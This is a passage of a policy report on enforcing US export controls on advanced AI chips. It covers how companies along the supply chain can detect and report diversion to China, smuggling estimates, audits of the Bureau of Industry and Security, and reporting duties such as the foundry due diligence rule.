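# Companies as partners in enforcing export controls on advanced AI chips

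## How chip export controls are enforced, and why companies come first

Export controls are government rules on which goods may leave a country, where they may go and who may use them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS regulates dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists six other departments that take part. For example, the State, Defense and Energy departments help judge licence applications, and the Justice Department prosecutes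 violations.

Officials in these departments seldom meet the people who buy chips, but the companies that design the chips, build them into servers, ship them, finance the sales and house the machines deal with those buyers every day. When chips go to a forbidden buyer, one of these companies can usually notice before any official can, so much of the enforcement depends on whether it looks and what it does about what it finds.

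### What the controls restrict

The controls work mostly by requiring a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular export. The October 2022 rule set performance thresholds and required a licence from BIS to send any chip above them to China. BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse unless the applicant produced enough evidence to justify approval. Two more rules in October 2023 tightened the controls and widened their scope.

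Licence requirements can also apply after a chip has left the United States. Reexporting it from one foreign country to another can require a licence, as can transferring it between two parties within one foreign country. "Foreign direct product" provisions extend the requirements to chips that foreign plants make with certain American technology, which matters because most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports of specified items need a licence. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, use or place that its export rules or licence forbid. Smuggling chips into China is the clearest example, but diversion can also happen inside a Malaysian data centre if control of the machines passes to a prohibited company.

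The policy has both tightened and loosened since 2025. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 BIS eased the terms for China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that BIS now decides case by case on chips with less than 21,000 points of total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of computing power, and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall roughly at that level. The conditions for approval are strict. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must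 test every consignment. The Chinese buyer must also run know-your-customer checks to establish who its own customers are, including those who would only use the chips remotely, and what they will do with the chips.

This easing covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A reexport from a third country still faces the presumption of denial, and so, according to the same lawyers, does a sale to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of high-end chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need a licence. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats the guidance as an admission that the department had failed to enforce its controls. It says the department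 dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without saying whether the rule's licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad still applied, and that American firms may have sold to those buyers without licences for a year. The guidance also let firms keep using chips they had already bought without a licence.

"Confession" is probably too strong, since Morgan Lewis had concluded in January that the duty still applied. But there was confusion about which parts of the old rule remained, and a seller who wanted to believe that a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia needed no licence could cite it.

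The newest change took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could generally rent them in a foreign data centre, so long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, which is low by industry standards, since about 570 chips at the January ceiling would reach it. Data centres that take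 on such customers later also need a licence, and those that already served them have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

### What a seller has to know

Several of these duties depend on what the exporter knows, which the EAR define broadly to include "an awareness of a high probability". A seller therefore cannot avoid these duties by choosing not to ask questions. In practice, the test is whether there are red flags, meaning facts about a transaction that should make a seller suspect diversion and inquire before going ahead. Morgan Lewis warns exporters that a buyer's signed promise to obey the rules does not override red flags that suggest the promise is false.

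The case of ALX Solutions, a small California exporter, shows what red flags can look like. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with using the company to send AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the founders set it up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips. Its paperwork named freight forwarders, the firms that arrange transport, as the final users of the goods, and its money came from companies that were not receiving any goods. No single business partner was likely to see all of this, but a supplier could have checked the company's age, a forwarder could have seen that it was listed as the final user, and a bank could have seen who was paying.

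The penalty for violating export controls depends on the company's state of mind. Grunewald and Fist (2025) explain in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that BIS can impose civil penalties without evidence that the company knew of a violation, while a criminal conviction requires that it broke the rules wilfully. Knowledge can still matter in civil cases, because some licence requirements apply only to exporters that have it. A company that ships a restricted chip to Shenzhen without a licence is liable whatever it believed. Under the new data-centre rule, however, the duty to get a licence begins only with knowledge, so an exporter that neither knew of diversion nor had reason to think it highly probable has not committed a violation.

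BIS has also reportedly been reluctant to use its civil power. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged it to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to look into red flags. Grunewald and Fist think the present arrangement rewards companies for doing the least due diligence that keeps them out of legal trouble. That seems to describe the incentive correctly, though individual firms may not all act on it.

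### From designer to cloud customer

Nvidia designs its export-controlled chips in California, and a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes them. A server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus builds several of these chips into a server and sells it, directly or through a distributor, to a company that owns a data centre or rents space in one. That company may train its own AI models on the server, or it may be a cloud provider, which rents out computing by the hour to customers who never see the machine and may not know what country it is in.

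At each of these handovers, someone other than an official usually decides whether to accept the next buyer. BIS does not review a sale beforehand if it needs no licence, and the exporter decides whether the facts call for one. Ordinary sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand needed no licence until November 2026, and ordinary sales to much of the world still need none. Even when BIS does review a sale, it relies on the seller. The January 2026 rule for China, for example, consists largely of things the exporter must certify.

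A seller can learn a lot from an order alone, as the case of OBON, a firm in Bangkok, shows. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China, and OBON reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of them. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that servers on that scale would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Anyone who took OBON's order could have asked where it planned to power the servers. BIS guidance from May 2025 had already listed a shortage of power or cooling as a warning sign, but BIS officials could ask about this only after they learned of the order.

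The same case illustrates the risk of relying on sellers, because the people prosecutors accuse worked for one. The seller is the first to assess a buyer, and may do so dishonestly or prefer not to do so at all.

The original seller sees less the further its chips move along the chain. According to Chinese financing filings, a company that distributes drones acquired banned Nvidia servers from an online liquor retailer's subsidiary and now rents them, inside China, to the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, Nvidia would have had to trace its chips through at least two owners with no obvious business in AI to find out who was using them.

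### How many chips get through

Nobody has a count of the chips smuggled into China. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips into the country in 2024. By June 2025, they had a series of press investigations to draw on and used a statistical model to extrapolate from known cases. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips.

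The most recent full estimate of smuggling is *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Its median estimate is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and a newer chip counts as more than one, so the figure is not directly comparable with Grunewald and Fist's earlier one. Counted in chips, Epoch's estimate is about 466,000 over two years. The 2024 portion, 169,000 chips, is not far from what Grunewald and Fist found.

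Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first method starts from indictments and press reports of diverted chips and scales them up to account for undetected cases. The second starts from the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sells. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, which is close enough to be somewhat reassuring, although the second method relies on several assumptions from the CNAS paper.

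The first route is less reliable than it looks. About nine-tenths of the computing power in its list of cases comes from the Supermicro case and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and no court has found that either diversion took place. Nvidia says that it has since located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them were diverted. The larger unknown is how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch assumes that anywhere from 10% to 80% of diversion comes to light, and its estimate depends heavily on that share.

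Grunewald's wider estimate, from November 2026, is that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Much of that remote use was legal at the time, so the figure reflects what the old rules covered more than how well they were enforced.

The smuggling of advanced AI chips is no longer seriously disputed. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace routes that were still open in September, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long maintained that there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman,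 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### The size of BIS, and what a partner would add

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, 23% more than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee. That budget covers licensing as well as enforcement, and all dual-use goods as well as chips. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth more than ten times as much. Enforcement received $54.7 million in fiscal 2024, according to BIS (2025). For fiscal 2026 the bureau requested $313 million in total, including funding for 226 more enforcement positions, but Congress granted much less. For fiscal 2027 it has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

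The bureau is even more thinly staffed abroad. In mid-2025 Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit what it can investigate inside China. More money would help with some of this, but officials still wouldn't be present when a distributor in Singapore takes an order.

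Huang now makes a similar point. In his written testimony for the Senate hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and calls for industry and government to work in partnership. "Partnership" can mean very little, so it needs a definition. A company complies with export controls when it avoids violations itself, by getting the licences it needs, checking its buyers and refusing sales it has reason to think will end in diversion. An enforcement partner also looks for diversion, including after it has sold the chips, reports what it finds to the government, and acts on the government's warnings. A distributor that turns away a suspicious buyer has complied, but the buyer can try another distributor the next day, so a partner would also report the buyer to BIS.

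## What companies know and what governments know

Companies that help enforce export controls can report only what they know. Each company that handles a chip learns something different about the buyer, because one needs a delivery address, another a payment, and another a contract for space and power.

### What each company can see

The table follows a chip from its designer to the people who use it. It lists what each company can normally find out, which may be more than it chooses to record.

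| Company | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer (Nvidia) | Orders, the allocation of scarce chips among customers, serial numbers, support and warranty requests, software licences | Who holds a chip after the first buyer resells it |
| Server maker (Supermicro, Dell) | Which chips are in which server, who ordered it, the delivery address, warranty claims | Whether the server stays at that address |
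| Distributor | The buyer's staff, premises, business history and stated purpose | The buyer's real owners, if the buyer hides them |
| Freight forwarder | Sender, recipient, declared contents, the actual route, late changes of destination | Whether the contents match the declaration |
| Bank | Who pays, where the money comes from, who controls the account | Which goods the money buys, and whether they need a licence |
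| Data centre landlord | Who rents the space, how much power the machines draw, when they arrive and leave | Where the tenant bought the machines and what they compute |
| Cloud operator | Who rents the computing, how they pay, where they connect from, how much they use | Whether the customer is a front for someone else |

Some of this information is of limited use. Nvidia can tell from a chip's serial number which customer first received it, but only if someone reads the number off the machine and reports it to Nvidia. People who hold smuggled chips have little reason to do that. According to Digitimes, Nvidia says it supports only authorised products, so the owner of a broken smuggled server will probably have it repaired elsewhere.

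Nvidia can learn more about large orders. Grunewald and Fist note that these often involve a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, so Nvidia can find out who the intended user is before anything ships.

Remote use of chips is the hardest kind to detect for everyone except the cloud operator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting computing power through the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot get the chips themselves. A customer in China who rents a server in Malaysia never takes delivery of the chips, so freight forwarders and customs officers have no shipment to that customer to check. The operator knows who signed the contract and who pays, although the customer on record may be a front company.

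### What governments can see

American officials start with the records exporters file for goods leaving the United States and any required licence applications. But a server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia never passes through the United States, so there is no American export filing for it. Where there is a licence application, BIS mostly learns from it what the buyer told the seller.

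Foreign customs services can fill part of the gap. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). But customs officers see goods only when they cross a border, and mostly see what the sender has declared. Early in 2025, for example, Singapore accused three men of misleading suppliers about who would use a batch of Dell and Supermicro servers. Its investigators knew the servers had gone to Malaysia, but Fortune (2025) reported that they had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help finding out where the servers went next.

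Public records inside China sometimes reveal chips that have already arrived. For its September study, C4ADS (2026) found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese tax invoices show a larger sale, in which a company called Sharetronic sold 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million in May and June 2025. The invoices list the server models but not where Sharetronic got them. Supermicro and Dell could probably find that out from their own sales records if they had the serial numbers.

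Intelligence agencies can look for the people behind a purchase. Chung (2025) argues in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that the CIA and the National Security Agency can map smuggling routes and uncover shell companies in ways that BIS cannot, and that the Treasury already tracks suspicious flows of money. Chung, a former intelligence officer, says BIS gets this material late and in pieces, through one-off emails, briefing books and phone calls. The agencies are also wary of the work because the US government has long banned its own spying on behalf of particular companies, and they are unsure what the ban covers. Chung thinks that about ten intelligence staff working inside BIS would make a material difference. This is a practitioner's untested judgement, but it suggests that the government as a whole knows more than its export enforcers do.

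### Two audits of BIS's checks

BIS itself relies on end-use checks to find out what happened to exported goods. In these checks, an official visits the buyer before or after shipment to confirm who has the goods and how they are used. The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published two audits of these checks in 2026.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) covered end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The bureau's case system held 2,988 end-use checks for those two years, or roughly 1,500 a year for all controlled goods and all countries. The bureau had 11 export control officers abroad to do most of them. Of the 676 checks that concerned Russia or Belarus, the auditors examined 157 closely. These included all 38 in which officers had found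 signs of a violation, all 94 that officers had been unable to complete, and 25 of the 544 with a favourable result. The auditors also interviewed the eight specialists who choose which shipments to check.

The specialists had no common method. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back five years. Most did not know about or did not use BIS's main targeting guidelines, and none had carried out a risk assessment. They searched through millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". They worked with spreadsheets and an old case system that could not combine data sources or flag a suspicious shipment.

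Staff did not always follow up on the visits' findings. In 111 of the 157 cases, the auditors found supporting records missing from the system, and in seven of those cases, staff could not produce any documents. After the 94 incomplete checks, staff failed to add 15 of the parties to an internal watch list and added another 19 only when the auditors asked about them.

These failure rates probably overstate the problem in BIS's checks as a whole, since the auditors deliberately chose mostly checks that had gone badly, from a period when new sanctions on Russia had sharply increased the workload. BIS also objected, fairly, to the auditors' statement that it checks less than 1% of exported items, since most American exports, such as farm goods, need no such check. BIS cited the nearly 20% of Russia-related checks that did not end favourably as evidence that the checks work. This is less convincing,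 because in most of those cases the officer could not complete the check, although failing to find a company at its stated address is informative. BIS rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage hasty visits, so it still has no estimate of how many checks would be enough.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. The auditors counted 9.3 million exports and 642 checks after shipment, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. The number of checks per year ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open, some of them years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of the open checks, on goods worth $1.75 million. They had made most of the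 other visits, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. In 13 cases, this kept Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results off the watch list. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors.

BIS accepted both June recommendations but disputed the conclusion that it had "not taken adequate action", arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. That is true, and neither audit measured how well BIS detects smuggled AI chips. If anything, smuggled chips are harder to check, because nobody records them as exports to China. A smuggled chip may appear in the records as a sale to Malaysia, and an official would have to pick that sale out from the legitimate ones before anyone could do an end-use check.

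### The $120 million order

One order from 2024 shows how the information was divided. *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu, 2024), an investigation for the technology news site The Information, describes an electrical appliance company in eastern China that wanted 300 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. It took its $120 million order to a broker in Malaysia, who arranged for it to set up a Malaysian shell company to conceal its Chinese parent. According to Grunewald and Fist, the broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre. The servers stayed there for some weeks and then went to China. Liu's sources included eight smugglers, who may exaggerate, but also Nvidia employees, authorised distributors and procurement documents.

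Nvidia came closest to catching the scheme. According to a passage from the investigation quoted by Epoch AI, the order was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff to make sure the expensive equipment was properly installed. If they came while the servers were in the data centre, they would have seen what they expected.

Some of what the others saw has to be inferred. The seller of the servers dealt with a new Malaysian company that had a website, an email address and $120 million to spend. The bank that received the money could ask how a company with no history had got it. The landlord had a tenant who moved in 300 servers and soon moved them out, and the forwarder who collected them knew the next destination. The US government may have seen nothing. The sale to Malaysia would not normally have needed a licence, and if the servers came from a factory in Asia, there was no US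 export filing. In mid-2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald and Fist.

Nvidia knew that the 300 servers were supposed to be running in that data centre, and the landlord knew that they had gone. Together these facts would have exposed the scheme, but neither is suspicious alone, since most large orders are genuine and tenants do move their equipment. Nvidia could have learned that the servers were gone by returning a few months later, or perhaps by telephoning the landlord. That would have been too late to stop these servers from leaving, but Nvidia could still have refused the same broker's next customer and given BIS a name.

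Under the November 2026 rule, the same order would need a licence, so BIS would at least see the shell company's name before the servers shipped. But the broker could set up the next shell company in a country where ordinary sales still need no licence.

### The case for relying on companies

Private companies already had the facts that mattered about that order in their files, having collected them for their own purposes. Officials would need years to build similar records and would have to collect much of the information from the same companies.

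Cooperation from only a few of those companies would make a large difference. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% to 95%, and as of mid-2025 all the evidence of AI chip smuggling concerned Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's sales are concentrated too, with two direct customers accounting for 36% of its revenue in the year to January 2026, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). If Nvidia required its server makers and distributors to check their buyers more carefully, and refused to supply those that did not, the change would reach most of the trade without BIS having to deal with each reseller.

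Checking a buyer before a sale is also cheaper than looking for the goods afterwards. The seller already has the buyer's name, address and stated purpose, and can hold the servers until it gets satisfactory answers. An official who wants to find them later has to choose that shipment from millions, arrange the visit with an embassy and a foreign government, and travel there. A thorough investigation of one new company should cost no more than $120,000, which is one-thousandth of the price of the Malaysian order. Nvidia can also afford this more easily than BIS can, since its revenue last year, $215.9 billion, was about 900 times the bureau's budget. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that chip producers verify for themselves that their products reach only authorised buyers.

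Legal theorists have studied this kind of enforcement for decades. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose "gatekeeper liability", meaning penalties on private parties who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it, but who can disrupt it by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to approve false accounts is a gatekeeper. Such liability usually supplements punishment of the wrongdoers. It matters more in the chip trade, because many smugglers live in countries where American prosecutors cannot easily reach them, while the companies they buy from have offices in California and Texas.

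A gatekeeper is useful only if the wrongdoer needs its cooperation and it can recognise the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Few companies in the chip trade meet both conditions. A Chinese buyer who wants the best chips has no good substitute for Nvidia, so a refusal by Nvidia matters a lot, but Nvidia is often several sales away from that buyer. A landlord or freight forwarder can see the machines leave, but a smuggler can easily replace either.

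The landlord's information can therefore stop the next shipment only if it reaches Nvidia, which can cut off supply, or BIS, which can warn every seller at once. An enforcement partner combines two roles that Kraakman treated separately: the gatekeeper, who withholds cooperation, and the whistleblower, who discloses information.

Giving companies this role also has a drawback. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) examines laws that make large firms police their business partners by writing inspection rights into contracts and punishing violations. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators who are short of money, but warns that a badly designed version gives firms broad authority without accountability. In chip enforcement, for example, a genuine Malaysian start-up that Nvidia mistook for a front might lose access to the best chips and have nobody to appeal to.

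### How far down the chain sellers can see

The argument is weakest once distributors have resold the goods. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling probably happens at that stage, and sellers have little reason to look for it because the law rewards minimal due diligence.

The companies describe the problem differently. Nvidia says in its annual report that many businesses that use its chips buy them through multiple server makers, system integrators and distributors. It says it cannot assure investors that its suppliers, customers and agents will obey the law, and warns that it could be penalized for violations it knew nothing about. It has also said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". These statements imply that Nvidia has every reason to want to know more about where its chips go, but that the structure of the market prevents it from finding out.

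Other firms complain that the rules themselves are unclear. GAO interviewed industry representatives and analysed 145 public comments. It heard that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways, and that some companies have thousands of suppliers, each with its own interpretation. Companies had hired staff and outside lawyers to keep up, and some had stopped exporting until they understood what the rules allowed.

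Sellers can also point out that buyers lie to them. In the Singapore case, the suppliers are the alleged victims of the fraud. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade group, says some chip companies already do more than the law requires, such as verifying customers' addresses, forbidding resale in their contracts and auditing their distributors' sales. Grunewald and Fist note that the association does not identify the companies or say which measures each has taken, so outsiders cannot tell how common these practices are.

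Much of this is believable for small sales. The 56 chips that C4ADS found were part of much larger university contracts that uncredentialed companies had supplied. Nvidia could hardly be expected to track every card that one shop in Kuala Lumpur sells to another.

The excuse is much weaker in the large cases, because in many of them the front company dealt directly with a major seller. Federal investigators allege that a Texas businessman used a Houston shell company, Hao Global, to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo over eight months from October 2024, according to The Wire China. In a Florida case, prosecutors say that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front and shipped 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, Fortune (2026) reported. A seller can question why a property company wants 400 of these chips without tracing them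 through a chain of resellers.

Schemes that involve a large American seller are probably the easiest for prosecutors and journalists to discover, so the known cases may exaggerate how much sellers could have seen. But in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which dominate Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, the buyer was large enough for its suppliers to know it well. Better checks on the biggest buyers would therefore matter even if small resales went undetected.

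A company also partly chooses how much it knows about what happens to its products after a sale. It can require distributors to disclose their customers, and it can reserve the right to inspect the machines and then do so, as Nvidia eventually did at Megaspeed's data centres. It can also build chips that report roughly where they are. But a server maker that insists on inspections may learn something that obliges it to give up a profitable customer, while a competitor that asks fewer questions can take the order.

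## How companies report to the government

A distributor's doubts about a buyer, or a landlord's record of when servers were removed, can help BIS only if someone reports them. The law requires companies to report only some of what they know.

### Export filings

When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files a record called Electronic Export Information in a system run by the Census Bureau and the customs service. A shipment with more than $2,500 worth of one kind of goods generally needs a filing, and so does any shipment that requires a licence. The record lists the exporter, the buyer, any intermediary, the destination country, and the quantity, value and export classification of the goods. It also includes either a licence number or the reason that no licence is necessary. The filer must normally submit it at least two hours before departure for a plane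 and 24 hours before loading for a ship.

Specialists at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) search these records for shipments to inspect, and BIS agents use them as evidence, since a false filing is itself an offence. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the BIS rule that set the terms for selling chips to China, estimates that each filing takes three minutes.

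But the filer does not have to list the serial numbers of servers, so an official who learns of a smuggled machine in Shenzhen cannot use its number to look up the shipment it came in. The system also misses resales abroad and servers shipped straight from factories in Asia. Renting out a server leaves no record either. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The November 2026 rule narrows that exemption, but smaller rentals still leave no record.

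### Self-disclosures and tips

A company that thinks it may have broken the rules can make a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS, usually in the hope of a lower penalty. It sends a short notice first. If the violation looks serious, the company then has 180 days to send a full account of what it shipped, to whom, how the violation happened and who took part, along with supporting documents and a certification that the account is true. BIS assigns an agent and a lawyer to each of these cases, and it can close the case, negotiate a penalty or refer it to the Justice Department. For minor violations, such as a wrong code on a form, a brief account is enough, and BIS aims to settle the case within 60 days.

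These disclosures can give BIS names and internal documents that it would struggle to get from abroad, but they tend to arrive late. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a component made by TSMC in AI processors from Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. TSMC alerted the US government to a possible violation that month, according to a Reuters report cited by Grunewald and Fist. By then TSMC had made roughly $500 million worth of wafers, the silicon discs that become chips, for a Chinese design firm called Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei. That figure comes from an August 2026 letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026).

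A company also has to look for a violation before it can disclose one, and what it finds can restrict its business. The EAR forbid anyone to sell, move, finance or service goods they know were exported illegally. A server maker that inspects a customer's data centre and finds evidence of diversion must therefore stop supporting the diverted machines unless BIS gives it permission to continue.

Companies can also report each other. BIS takes tips, anonymously if the sender prefers, through a web form and a telephone hotline, and employees can use the same form. A tip has no required contents and no deadline. An agent decides whether it justifies a visit to the buyer, the detention of a shipment or a full investigation. A distributor could report a buyer it had turned away, or a landlord could report that 300 servers had been moved out after a few weeks. Neither has a duty to do so. The landlord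 may not know that the servers were controlled goods, and the distributor gains little from helping BIS protect its competitors. Agents must also consider that a tip may be malicious, because tips are an easy way to delay a rival's delivery.

### Certifications for chips sold to China

The January 2026 licences for China require far more information. An exporter that wants BIS to consider its application case by case must submit certifications through the bureau's online licensing system before the chips ship. In some of these, the exporter gives the chips' computing power, memory bandwidth and peak power consumption, explains any change since the model's launch, and reports how many it has shipped to customers in the United States, which lets BIS check that sales to China stay within the cap.

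Other certifications concern the people who will use the chips. The exporter must get a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer checks and physical security, and pass it to BIS. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must also list the intended remote users who are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. It must verify that the buyer will not give the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS and other departments use this information to decide whether to grant the licence, and BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant claims.

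BIS can confirm the claims about hardware quite easily. The independent laboratory tests a sample it picks from each batch, and the exporter sends BIS the result before shipping. The test can show that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said, but not who will use them. BIS's information about users is the Chinese buyer's description of its own customers, passed on by an exporter that wants to make the sale. The Institute for Security and Technology considers end use inside China "structurally very difficult" to verify, because buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

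The list of remote users also goes out of date, because it covers the users the buyer intends to serve when the exporter applies, and a cloud company may sign new customers every week. BIS can require later reports as a condition of a particular licence. Morgan Lewis suggests that exporters consider asking their buyers for periodic certifications anyway.

Still, BIS can use the certifications later. If a company on the Entity List turns out to be using the chips, investigators can compare the facts with what the exporter signed. Exporters are aware of this risk, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff included it in the title of its alert on the rule, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau – But Adds Compliance Burdens and Certification Risk*.

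### Reports from chip foundries

Foundries such as TSMC make chips that other firms design, and packaging firms then assemble and test them. Foundries used to rely largely on the designer's word for what the finished chip could do, so Sophgo could order Huawei's component from a foundry by passing it off as its own product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the foundry due diligence rule, reverses the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a 14- or 16-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption with a statement about the chip's capabilities from a source the bureau trusts, such as a designer or packaging firm on its approved lists.

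A chip designer can count as "authorized" before BIS approves it. According to ArentFox Schiff, it must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry reports to BIS. The foundry also fills in a know-your-customer form for each such designer. Its reports are due a month after each quarter ends. They let BIS see who is ordering advanced chips while a committee of officials decides which designers belong on the approved list.

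CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by a former TSMC lawyer and a trade specialist at the Washington think tank, points out that the rule makes foundries the main collectors of this information and responsible for verifying it. TSMC has good reason to take that seriously, since it faces a possible $1 billion penalty over Sophgo. But a front company with hidden Chinese money could register in an allied country and lie on the form, and BIS would depend on the foundry to notice. The rule also doesn't show where finished chips go. Nvidia was on the first list of approved designers, so TSMC can make Nvidia's chips without reporting who buys them.

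For much of 2026 it was unclear whether the rule still applied in full, because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. The House Select Committee on China warned in August that foundries might conclude they no longer had to check their customers, though it believed TSMC and others were still complying. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome. Morrison Foerster explains that designers who are neither approved nor authorized now have fewer ways to overcome it, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

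The allied designers' temporary status has also lasted longer than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned. They had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications. After that date, a designer keeps its authorized status for only 180 days after applying. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for these firms.

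### The proposal to register every large transfer

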